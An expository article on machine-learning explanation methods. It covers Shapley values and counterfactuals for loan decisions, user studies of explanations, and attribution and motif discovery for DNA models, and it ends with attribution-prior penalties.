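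The main argument for the conditional version is that the marginal one gives the model impossible rows. In the example above, it creates applicants who pay property tax but own no home. This is harmless for f = x₁, but a complicated model could output anything for such a row, because the training data contained none. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, argues that the model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance. The same objection applied to photographs with grey squares.

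Conditional scores can also reveal what a column is a proxy for. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't among the inputs, but it received a conditional score because it is correlated with them. The researchers suggest that such scores could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its designers left out, though they acknowledge that simpler correlation checks would also work.

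Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default. They changed each applicant's columns to the average value one at a time, in the order of their Shapley values, and the predicted risk fell much further when the order came from the marginal values. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a column's marginal score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is also how much the prediction falls when the column is set to its average.

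In the second task, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did because they also gave credit to the dropped genes. Some of this advantage came from the choice of model. Chen and colleagues found that with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, even marginal scores reflected the correlations.

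They conclude that neither version is right in general, which seems correct. A refused applicant wants to know what the bank's program did, so the applicant should get marginal scores, but impossible rows can distort those scores too.

Many users never make this choice. Lundberg and Lee, who popularised Shapley values in machine learning in 2017, defined them conditionally but approximated them with the marginal calculation. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, default to the marginal version.

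### Models that a person can work out by hand

Another option is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, mention point systems that people can memorise, and additive models, which have the form

f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

Each g depends on a single column, so the bank could draw it as a curve and an applicant could read off its contribution. The invented bank's formula is additive, so an applicant can check every step of the refusal by hand. An additive formula for pixels would be just as easy to calculate, but its weights wouldn't help a reader understand the result.

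A short rule can explain one decision by a complicated model and others like it. For example, the rule might be that the bank refuses 97% of applicants who earn less than $35,000 and have missed at least two payments. Such rules often use ranges of values, like the sugar ranges described earlier. They should be short enough to remember and reliable wherever they apply.

A stricter kind of rule guarantees the prediction, whatever the other columns contain. This standard can conflict with Shapley values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some yes/no functions of four or more columns, a column can have the largest Shapley value even though it appears in no minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction. The proof shows that "important" has at least two meanings, and it refutes Shapley values only for readers who want a guarantee.

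### The smallest change that alters the decision

A refused applicant may care less about how the score arose than about how to get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or change future ones. A counterfactual explanation is a row x′ that is as close as possible to the applicant's row x but gets a different decision:

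minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 60

The applicant's score of 48 is 12 points short. Any one of these changes would be enough:

- earn $40,000 instead of $34,000
- owe $2,000 instead of $8,000
- have five years in the job instead of two
- have missed no payments instead of two

The attribution wouldn't have led the applicant to this list. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, debt contributes only −2, the smallest of the four contributions, yet paying off $6,000 may be the quickest way to get the loan. The contribution is small because the applicant's debt is close to average, and reducing that debt could still have a large effect.

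Which change is smallest depends on how we compare dollars with years. If we count units in the table, with money in thousands, the smallest change is two fewer missed payments. But nobody can undo a missed payment, so researchers often require that a counterfactual be actionable, meaning that the person could make the change. Chen and colleagues' default experiment didn't meet this requirement, because it could set the applicant's age to the average.

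Even a possible change can have side effects. If the applicant raises her income to $40,000 by changing employers, her years in the job drop to zero. Her new score is 80 − 16 + 0 − 12 = 52, and the bank refuses again. The counterfactual was correct about the program, but only if her income changed and every other column stayed the same. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, warn against reading an actionable explanation as a causal one. Raising the recorded income would change the decision, but this doesn't show that income causes people to repay.

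Actionability is also too narrow a standard for some purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan. A reason such as "You missed two payments" doesn't tell applicants what to do next, but an applicant who never missed a payment can dispute it.

### Testing explanations on people

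Even without marked regions, researchers working with tables can test whether an explanation helps someone do a task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two columns (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Both versions of the model made the same predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

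Participants who saw the weights of the two-column model were best at predicting its output, which they could calculate from $350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot and a constant. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-column model, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the predictions.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the weights should have helped them notice the error. A repeat with prices divided by ten gave the same result.

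Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual combination also removed it. So visible weights don't always make people worse at catching errors, but they never helped in these four experiments. The participants were members of the public, and someone who prices apartments for a living might have noticed the odd number of bathrooms anyway.

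Hase and Bansal ran the same kind of test on tables and text. Students studied a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs, before and after seeing explanations of the examples they had studied. For the table, the model used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on the table and by 0.99 on film reviews. This fits the idea that a weight on "age" or "education" carries over to the next person better than a weight on one word carries over to the next review. The evidence is thin, though, with fewer than 200 responses for each result and a margin of error of about nine points. Four other explanation methods made no clear difference on the table.

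Later studies have found that explanations affect people's confidence and reliance more consistently than their accuracy. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Each case came with no explanation or with one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they filled in absent columns. No version reliably improved accuracy. Conditional scores multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58, while marginal scores had no clear effect (1.11). People tended to be less confident when the scores were concentrated on a few columns, although researchers often assume such scores are easier to use.

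*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found something similar when language models wrote the explanations for predictions from census and student tables. The type of explanation affected how often people followed the prediction, but not how often they were right. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to work less well than mildly persuasive ones.

Counterfactuals have a mixed record too. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared them with rules and importance scores. Among participants who perceived the model as highly accurate, confidence was highest with rules (4.07, against 3.97 for counterfactuals and 3.61 for importance scores), but participants agreed with the model most when given counterfactuals.

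In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices using a model's prediction and either no explanation or one of three. The explanations were importance scores, a single counterfactual house, or a counterfactual with a range for each column. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group with no explanation. That group also chose to rely on the model more often, except when the researchers hid three of the ten columns. The study found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so Röber and colleagues go too far in concluding that ranges are clearly superior. None of the explanations helped people predict the model's output for a new house.

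An explanation that increases trust in a model isn't always better. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) showed people a loan model trained on data in which 31% of men but only 11% of women qualified. One chart compared a man and a woman who were identical in every column except sex, and only one of them got the loan. The study reports that comprehension and trust were inversely related. People who understood the explanations had good reason to trust this model less, so scoring explanations by how much they increased trust would have favoured the ones people understood least.

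## What must an explanation of a DNA sequence show?

A refused loan applicant can understand an explanation that refers to table columns because the columns have names. But a DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for chemical units called bases. Watson (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics*, points out that a small child can classify pictures of animals, while experts generally can't predict someone's health by looking at a genetic sequence.

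Many models of DNA predict whether a particular protein, such as a transcription factor, binds to a sequence. Transcription factors regulate genes by attaching to short patterns in the DNA, called motifs. In ChIP-seq experiments, researchers collect the DNA fragments bound to a protein and map them to the genome. The resulting peaks, usually a few hundred bases wide, show roughly where the protein binds but not which bases it recognises. Biologists hope that an explanation of the model's prediction will identify those bases.

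### Motifs and logos

A protein that binds DNA rarely binds only one exact sequence. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives GATAA and GATTA as examples of sequences that the protein GATA1 binds. Biologists therefore often describe a motif with a position weight matrix, a table of the probability of each base at each position. For these two sequences, the table could have G, A and T in the first three positions, A or T with equal probability in the fourth, and A in the fifth.

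A sequence logo draws the table as a row of stacked letters. The height of each stack is

height = 2 + Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over the four bases and p is the probability of each. A position that always has the same base gets the full height of 2, an even choice between A and T gets 1, and a position where anything goes gets 0. The logo for this motif has four tall letters and one shorter stack of A and T.

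A program scores how well a piece of DNA matches by adding up log₂(p / background frequency) over the positions. If A and T each make up 30% of the surrounding DNA and C and G each make up 20%, GATAA scores 8.27. Farooq, Atito and colleagues note in *Transformer models in genomics* (2026) that such tables assume a fixed length and treat each position as independent.

A sequence can match a protein's motif well without the protein binding there. By chance, a given six-base sequence would appear about once in 4,096 bases, or more than 700,000 times in the three billion bases of the human genome. Whether a protein binds a particular copy depends partly on what lies nearby. Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, call the rules for this a soft syntax, which covers how densely the motifs occur, how far apart they are, which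 way they point and which other proteins bind beside them.

An explanation of a DNA prediction has to work at three levels: single bases, motifs and the arrangement of motifs. A high score on a single base, like a high score on a single pixel, is not very informative by itself. The scores on neighbouring bases have to form a motif, and the motifs in many sequences have to reveal rules about how they are arranged.

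A model of DNA may have learned a pattern that no biologist has described, so people may not be able to check an explanation of it against what they already know, as they can when an explanation of an image highlights a cow. Watson lists three reasons for explaining a model (checking it for bias, catching errors and discovering something about the world) and finds that discovery has dominated in genomics. When the goal is discovery, the explanation is also a hypothesis about cells. It can be wrong because it misdescribes the model or because the model learned something false.

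### Mutating one base at a time

In silico mutagenesis ("in silico" means on a computer) is the removal formula adapted to DNA:

1. Record the model's prediction for the original sequence.
2. Change one base to each of the other three letters and record the three new predictions.
3. Repeat this at every position.

The three changes can stay separate or go into one score:

score of base i = f(x) − average of f over the three mutants

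Replacing each base in a 200-base sequence with each of the three alternatives, one at a time, produces 600 mutants. Each mutant is still a possible piece of DNA, so the method avoids unnatural inputs such as a photograph with a grey square over part of it. But the new base can itself affect the model's prediction, so a change in the prediction may not be due only to the loss of the original base.

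In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) studied a network that predicts whether the letters ATG in a human DNA sequence mark where a cell starts building a protein. They took 1,195 start sites that the network had classified correctly and tried every possible single-letter substitution outside the ATG, 717,000 in all. Only 18,682 of these, or 2.6%, reversed the prediction.

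The most influential single positions were the one three bases before the start codon (ATG) and the one just after it. Biologists already knew these to be the most important parts of the surrounding pattern, called the Kozak sequence. However, most of the mutations that reversed the prediction created a stop codon, a three-base sequence that ends the protein early. The original bases at those places needn't have supported the prediction at all, so a high score there may mean only that a stop codon would be harmful at that point.

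Ozbulak and colleagues then used the 18,682 mutants to test seven attribution methods. They knew which mutation had reversed each prediction, so they checked whether the highest score in the mutant fell on the mutated three-letter word (or anywhere in the Kozak sequence, if the mutation was there). Layer-wise relevance propagation did best, at 45.1%, and Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did worst, at 7.0%. The best method found 97.9% of the new stop codons but only 3.3% of the other mutations after the start site.

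Flaws in the methods may not fully explain that gap. A stop codon is strong evidence against a start site, while another mutation may only push a borderline prediction across the threshold. In that case, the strongest evidence against the start site could lie elsewhere in the sequence, and a correct map would fail the test.

In silico mutagenesis can also miss a motif that appears more than once. Suppose a model outputs 0.90 if a sequence contains at least one copy of GATAA and 0.05 otherwise. If the sequence has two copies, mutating a base in one leaves the other intact, and the output stays at 0.90. Every base scores zero, as the cow and the grass did for the classifier that needed only one of them. Mutating two positions at once could reveal the copies, but a 200-base sequence has 19,900 pairs of positions with nine double mutants each, so testing every pair would require 179,100 mutants.

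### DeepLIFT and the reference sequence

Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, avoids this blind spot by comparing the whole input with a reference input. It runs both through the network, records how much each unit's activity differs between them, and then works backwards from the output, dividing each difference among the units that fed into it. The contributions always add up to the difference in output. To pass credit through a layer, the method uses a multiplier:

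multiplier = (contribution of x to t) / (change in x from its reference)

The multipliers are multiplied along each path through the network and summed over the paths, much as a program computes gradients.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network that needs only one of two inputs:

h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), y = 1 − h

When both inputs are 1, the output y is 1. Setting either input to 0 doesn't change y, and the gradient is zero. In a reference where both inputs are 0, y is 0. From the reference to the real input, the sum inside the brackets falls from 1 to −1, and each input accounts for −1 of that −2 change. But h falls only from 1 to 0, so the multiplier at this step is −1 / −2 = 0.5. Each input therefore contributes −0.5 to h and +0.5 to y. Two copies of a motif would share the contribution in the same way.

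Some predictions instead need two motifs together, which resembles the function min(x₁, x₂). DeepLIFT's simpler rule, Rescale, gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients do. A second rule, RevealCancel, gives each input half the credit. It averages the effect of the positive contributions with and without the negative ones, and does the same for the negative contributions with and without the positive ones.

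As with the loan applicant, the scores also depend on the reference. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used either the average frequency of each base or shuffled copies of the sequence. A shuffled copy has exactly as many Gs and Cs as the original, so if a model relies only on these counts, there will be almost no difference in output to explain. If the sequence has an unusual composition, comparing it with average base frequencies would give that composition credit.

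The method was tested on random sequences of 200 bases, planted with up to three copies of motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. One network was trained on three tasks: detecting GATA1's motif, detecting TAL1's, and detecting whether both were present.

A TAL1 motif should score high when the question is about TAL1 or about both TAL1 and GATA1, but low when it is only about GATA1. A method therefore can't pass just by finding every motif. A version of guided backpropagation failed this test by giving TAL1 motifs credit for the GATA1 question. When the question was about both, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave clear TAL1 motifs a total score of zero or less, and the RevealCancel rule fixed this. The random background can also contain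 near-copies of a motif by chance, such as CAGTTG instead of CAGATG, and some gradient methods scored these too high.

### Why gradients are noisy on DNA

A network usually receives each base as four numbers, one for each letter, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). The four numbers always add up to 1. A gradient also measures how the output would change if all four rose together, which can't happen in DNA, so the training data don't limit how the network responds to that change.

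*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) removes this part of the gradient by subtracting the average of the four values at each position. If the gradient is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for each other letter, the average is 0.6, and the corrected values are 0.3 for A and −0.1 for the rest. On artificial sequences with planted motifs, this correction consistently brought the maps closer to the right answer.

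Photographs don't have this problem, because a pixel can become slightly brighter and still be a pixel. In silico mutagenesis avoids it too, because it only swaps whole letters. Majdandzic and colleagues stress that their correction removes only one source of noise. Another remedy penalises rapidly fluctuating scores during training.

### From scores to motifs

Even clean scores describe only one sequence at a time. The program TF-MoDISco combines scores across a dataset. It cuts out short stretches with high scores, groups similar ones, then aligns and averages each group into a motif that a biologist can draw as a logo and look up in a database.

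Researchers also try to read motifs directly from the filters in a network's first layer, which respond to short patterns. But Tseng and colleagues explain that training tends to spread one motif over several filters. They consider TF-MoDISco a slow and fragile way around this problem, and report that finding the motifs typically takes more than ten times as long as training the network.

The ARGMINN network is trained with a penalty that discourages two filters from responding to the same piece of DNA, so that each filter learns its own motif. In its developers' comparison, ARGMINN generally missed the fewest relevant motifs and produced the fewest duplicates. TF-MoDISco recovered many of the relevant motifs but also returned many duplicates and patterns that matched no relevant motif.

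Tseng and colleagues compared each discovered motif with the closest known one and called a pattern extraneous if it matched no relevant motif. This is fair when researchers have planted the motifs, because they know everything there is to find. On real data, it would count a motif that nobody had yet described as an error. Comparison with known motifs can show that a method recovers them, but it penalises the new discoveries that genomics researchers most want.

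### Rules about spacing

In 2021, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues published BPNet, a network that predicts, base by base, where four proteins bind to DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells. They used DeepLIFT to score how much each base contributed to a prediction and TF-MoDISco to collect the motifs. To find how spacing affects binding, they placed pairs of motifs at different distances and recorded how the predicted binding changed.

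Binding sites for one of the proteins, Nanog, tended to be separated by multiples of about 10.5 bases, the length of one turn of the DNA helix, so the sites face the same side. This periodic spacing appears only when one compares many arrangements, so a map of a single sequence could not have shown it. The researchers also found that one protein's motif could strengthen another protein's binding without the reverse being true, and they tested this by editing single bases in living cells.

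Tseng and colleagues' network recovered the rule that the two halves of the REST protein's motif lie either next to each other or about 9 to 14 bases apart.

In *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026) tested whether such rules can be recovered when the answer is known. They built 300-base sequences in which the positive examples contained pairs of motifs 8 to 15 bases apart. The negative examples contained motifs from the same pool, but at least 40 bases apart, so the network couldn't separate the two groups just by checking which motifs were present.

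The pairs were read from the network's attention weights. On a dataset with 60 planted pairs, a basic network recovered them with an F1 of 0.33. Adding a recurrent layer, which reads the sequence in order, raised the network's classification score from 0.88 to 0.96 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the F1 for the pairs rose only to 0.36. A network can become much better at its task without the rules becoming much easier to extract.

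Jabeen and Ben-Hur had no list of true pairs for real DNA, so they counted how many pairs each method found and looked for matches in a database of proteins known to interact. A longer list may contain more correct pairs or more mistakes, so the counts are weak evidence of accuracy.

### How researchers check their explanations

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed how researchers in genomics validate explanations. They searched abstracts and found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025, including some about tables of gene expression. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each paper and record which explanation methods the researchers used, how they checked the results, how many successful examples they showed and whether they reported any failures. The model checked its own answers in a second pass.

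According to this survey, 86% of the papers used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the results made sense. Most showed one to three successes, usually without reporting whether the researchers had examined other cases. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an explanation in the laboratory.

One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the language model on 98% of the answers overall and 96% of those about validation. A sample of 100 would contain only about three papers with laboratory tests, so the 2.81% figure is less precise than it looks. Laboratory tests would still be rare even if the true figure were three times as high.

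Using one method can be reasonable, as when someone chooses in silico mutagenesis to see the predicted effect of single mutations. Showing only successes is harder to defend, especially if researchers treat every unexpected result as a possible discovery. Zhou and colleagues told the language model not to count a result as a reported failure if the paper presented it only as a novel finding.

### An audit with five proteins

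To find out what this habit might hide, Zhou and colleagues trained three existing DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) to predict the binding of five proteins. They explained the predictions with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one base affects the model's predictions for the bases at other positions.

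The methods often disagreed. When Zhou and colleagues ranked all the positions in a sequence by score, no two methods had an average correlation above 0.373. For the 20 highest-scoring positions, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients overlapped most, with an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.494. This means that they shared about 13 of the 20 positions, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as agreement on fewer than half.

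Some of the disagreement between methods is also harmless. Most bases in a sequence probably matter little, and two methods can rank them differently while finding the same motif. The categorical Jacobian concerns the model's predictions of other bases, not of binding, so it need not agree with the other methods. For one protein, MAX, DNABERT-2 classified only 58.7% of the sequences correctly, so there was little for the methods to explain.

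Zhou and colleagues tested faithfulness with deletion and insertion curves, using N, the letter for an unknown base, in place of missing bases. Integrated gradients and in silico mutagenesis did relatively well, but no method was best throughout. For two proteins, SP1 and TBP, every method's deletion score was close to 1, the worst possible score, because the predictions barely fell until most of the sequence had been replaced.

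The explanations were compared with annotated binding sites from the UniBind database. For each sequence, a window as long as the annotated site was placed where the scores had the highest total, and the comparison measured how much of the site the window covered. The table shows the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3, which was the most accurate of the three models for every protein with complete figures. The fourth column, calculated from the dataset sizes, includes the sequences in which the protein doesn't bind.

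| Protein | Why Zhou and colleagues chose it | Model's accuracy | Sequences with an annotated site | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | long, clear motif | 95.0% | 41% | median above 0.5 |
| MAX | long, clear motif | 88.5% | 26% | median 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | short, variable motif | 94.1% | 35% | median 0.2–0.4, near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | binds in DNA rich in G and C | 87.2% | 11% | near 0 |
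| TBP | binds in DNA rich in A and T | 85.3% | 5% | near 0 |

From any row, one could easily pick a few sequences whose scores fit the motif perfectly. Zhou and colleagues show one such success and one failure, and report that failures were far more common for most of the proteins.

This overlap score is a localisation criterion, with a binding site in place of the box around the cow. Detection-style tests can therefore work in genomics. They work for CTCF because, as in many photographs, the evidence lies in one patch that researchers can mark in advance.

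Even the CTCF result needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues centred every sequence on the summit of its ChIP-seq peak, where binding sites tend to be. A window placed in the middle of every sequence might therefore score well without any model, as pointing at the centre did for photographs. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with random scores but report overlaps only for the five methods.

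### Why did the overlap fall to zero?

For SP1 and TBP, the models may have predicted binding without using the motif. SP1 binds in regions with many Gs and Cs. Zhou and colleagues matched the negative examples to the positive ones by chromosome and length, but they don't mention matching them by base composition. If they didn't, a model could do well by counting letters. They included these proteins to test for this shortcut, and they conclude that composition biased the explanations.

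If a model predicts binding by counting letters, an explanation that spreads its scores across the sequence is correct. Highlighting the SP1 motif would be misleading, just as a map that outlines the horse is misleading when the image classifier relied on the source tag. The deletion curves are consistent with letter counting, because evidence spread over a whole sequence remains until most of the bases are removed, whatever the order. But they are also consistent with a bad ranking of the bases. Shuffling each sequence would help distinguish these two possibilities, because it destroys most motifs but keeps the letter counts. If the model still predicted binding after shuffling, it would have been relying on those counts.

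A short motif causes a different problem. A window three bases off still covers 84% of a 19-base site, about the length of CTCF's motif, but only half of a six-base site like GATA1's. Short motifs also occur more often by chance, so the window has more false matches to land on. Motif length may also explain the weak result for MAX. Zhou and colleagues chose MAX as an easy case with a long motif, but the core of that motif is only six bases, CACGTG.

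Some models make explanations less precise because they don't read single bases. DNABERT-2 first groups the bases into longer pieces, so a score for one piece can't show which of its bases mattered.

The annotation may also be wrong. The experiments behind UniBind's sites, which Zhou and colleagues describe as experimentally validated, locate a site only to within a peak. UniBind then uses a position weight matrix to find a good match near the peak's summit. The "true" site is thus partly the output of another model, which assumes a fixed length and independent positions. If a protein binds a poor match, or binds through a partner protein, the peak may have no annotated site or the wrong one.

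Only 5% of the TBP sequences have an annotated site, and TBP's best-known motif, the TATA box, is missing from most human promoters, the regions where genes start. A model that predicts TBP binding at promoters without a TATA box has to use other features, and it may still use them when a TATA box is present. The test can't distinguish an explanation that correctly shows the model using those features from one that misses the motif.

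Faithfulness tests don't require such annotations, but they don't show biological function. In *AttnGen*, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) trained a network to tell human DNA from worm DNA. When they masked the bases with the highest scores, accuracy fell from 96.9% to nearly chance. The network evidently needed those bases, but the result doesn't show what they do in a human or a worm.

### Testing the hypothesis in the laboratory

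Biologists can sometimes check whether a highlighted motif matters by changing real DNA. In a reporter assay, they attach a stretch of DNA to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, and large versions test thousands of sequences at once. If mutating the motif silences the gene and mutating an equally long stretch beside it doesn't, the motif matters in the cell, even if no database lists it.

A laboratory result tests the model and the explanation together. If in silico mutagenesis gives a base a high score but the real mutation has no effect, the model was wrong about the cell, but the explanation may still be faithful because the score is the model's own prediction for the mutant. To judge the explanation itself, researchers need a test on the model, such as Ozbulak and colleagues' mutations, where the change is measured in the network's prediction.

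Testing mutations one at a time can miss the same effects in the laboratory as on a computer. If a cell needs only one of two copies of a motif, breaking either copy alone will have no effect, and a biologist might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The biologist would have to break both copies to see that they do.

Laboratory tests are expensive, so researchers tend to test the explanations that look most convincing. Zhou and colleagues point out that this leaves the failures untested. They recommend registering the targets before the experiment, publishing every result, and choosing the targets at random from the whole range of explanation scores, including known functional sites with low scores. They would run the cheaper checks first and stop if several explanation methods give very different results or do no better than random scores.

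### Features inside a genomic model

The explanations described so far score parts of the input or combine those scores into motifs. Researchers have also begun to examine what large genomic models represent internally. One such model is Evo 2, which Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). It learned to predict the next base in genomes from many kinds of organism, without labels for genes or binding sites.

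Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Evo 2, as others had done with language models. Some features were active at the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. Others matched transcription factor motifs, structural elements of proteins, or viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes.

These features can mark things that no short motif captures, such as an entire viral insertion. Biologists can check them by again comparing locations, this time against existing maps of the genome. As with the "lamp" units in image networks, a match doesn't show how the feature affects a prediction. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the feature and see whether the prediction changes.

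A feature that matches no known annotation is harder to interpret. It could be an unnamed biological element, or it could reflect repeated sequences or composition. Language models can describe text features because people can read the passages that activate them. A biologist can learn much less from a list of DNA sequences that activate a feature, so interpreting an unknown feature may require an experiment.

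## Can each data type's standard be written as a formula?

Researchers usually train a model first and judge its explanations afterwards, by comparing the attribution scores with a box, a motif or the result of an experiment. Some instead start by specifying what a good explanation should look like, then train the model until its attributions fit. They need a formula that turns any set of scores into a number, because a model can't be trained on an instruction such as "highlight something a biologist would recognise".

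Ordinary training adjusts a model to minimise its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. An attribution prior adds a second term:

loss + λ × penalty(scores)

The penalty is high when the attribution scores have the wrong form, and λ sets its weight relative to prediction error. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the idea by penalising the gradients of features, including those that experts had marked as irrelevant. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) used penalties that don't need these expert labels, because they compare the scores with one another. Unlike an attribution prior, which changes the model, GNNExplainer and L-MAC penalise large masks without changing the model they explain.

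### Five penalties

Erion and colleagues wrote penalties for photographs, gene activity and health records. *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models* (Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) presented one for DNA, four years before Tseng's ARGMINN network. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) used one to select words from a text. In the table, abs means a number's size regardless of its sign.

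| Data | What the researchers expect | Penalty to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | neighbouring pixels have similar scores | Σ abs(φᵢ − φⱼ), over neighbouring pixels |
| Gene activity | linked genes have similar scores | Σ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)², over linked genes |
| Health table | few columns matter | −Σᵢ Σⱼ abs(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ) / (p × Σ φ̄ᵢ), over all columns |
| DNA | scores don't flicker from base to base | 1 − Σ wₖmₖ, over frequencies |
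| Text | the selected words are few and adjacent | λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ abs(zₜ − zₜ₋₁), over words |

Here φᵢ is the score of part i for one input, and φ̄ᵢ is the average size of that score over the dataset. Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between two genes, and p is the number of columns. The health penalty is minus twice the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all the scores are equal and close to 1 when one column has nearly all of the total score.

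The DNA penalty uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of scores as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. Wave k has a share mₖ and a weight wₖ. The weight is 1 if the wave is slow enough to fit a motif of six or seven bases, and smaller if the wave is faster. The penalty doesn't depend on where the motifs are, or directly on how many there are.

For text, zₜ is 1 if the model selects word t and 0 if it doesn't. The first term counts the selected words, and the second counts the places where a selection starts or stops. This penalty therefore applies to a selection of words, while the other four apply to attribution scores.

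### One list, two verdicts

Each list below contains eight invented scores that add up to 8. The scores could belong to a row of pixels or to the columns of a table. A lower penalty is better.

| Scores | Smoothness penalty (photographs) | Sparsity penalty (health tables) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | −1.75 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4 | −1.00 |
| 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | 14 | −1.00 |
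| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four lists, the first has the lowest sparsity penalty and the highest smoothness penalty, and the reverse is true of the last. The two middle lists have the same sparsity penalty because the formula ignores the order of the scores. Ignoring order is appropriate for a table, whose columns can be in any order, but not for a photograph.

The network penalty can conflict with the sparsity penalty, even though both apply to tables. Gene activity data is a table with one column per gene. Suppose the third to sixth columns are four genes, each linked to the other three with a strength of 1. The network penalty is then 3 × 8² = 192 for the first list and 0 for the second. The network penalty favors spreading credit over related columns, while the sparsity penalty favors concentrating it in a few, so no single formula describes a good explanation of a table.

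### Did the models get better?

A model trained to have smooth scores will have smoother scores, so smoother-looking maps are weak evidence that the penalty helps. An improvement in something the penalty doesn't measure, such as accuracy on new data, would be better evidence.

Erion and colleagues calculated their scores with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that draws its baselines from the training data:

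score of part i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The average runs over random baselines x′ and random values of α between 0 and 1. One random draw per training step was enough in the image experiments, whereas integrated gradients would need 20 to 300 gradient calculations. However, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that explicit penalties don't scale easily and looks for training procedures that make attributions more robust without them.

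For photographs, the smoothness penalty made a network more robust but less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, accuracy fell from 93% to 85%. When Erion and colleagues added heavy random noise to the test pictures, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. They had allowed accuracy to fall by up to 10%; when they limited the fall to 1%, the network was only modestly more robust, and penalising plain gradients worked about as well.

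*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) uses a different standard for images: the attribution should highlight the same things in a picture and its mirror image. Its penalty for violating this standard raised one network's stability score from 0.14 to 0.27 but slightly reduced accuracy. The standard wouldn't work for text, because reversing a sentence doesn't produce a valid sentence.

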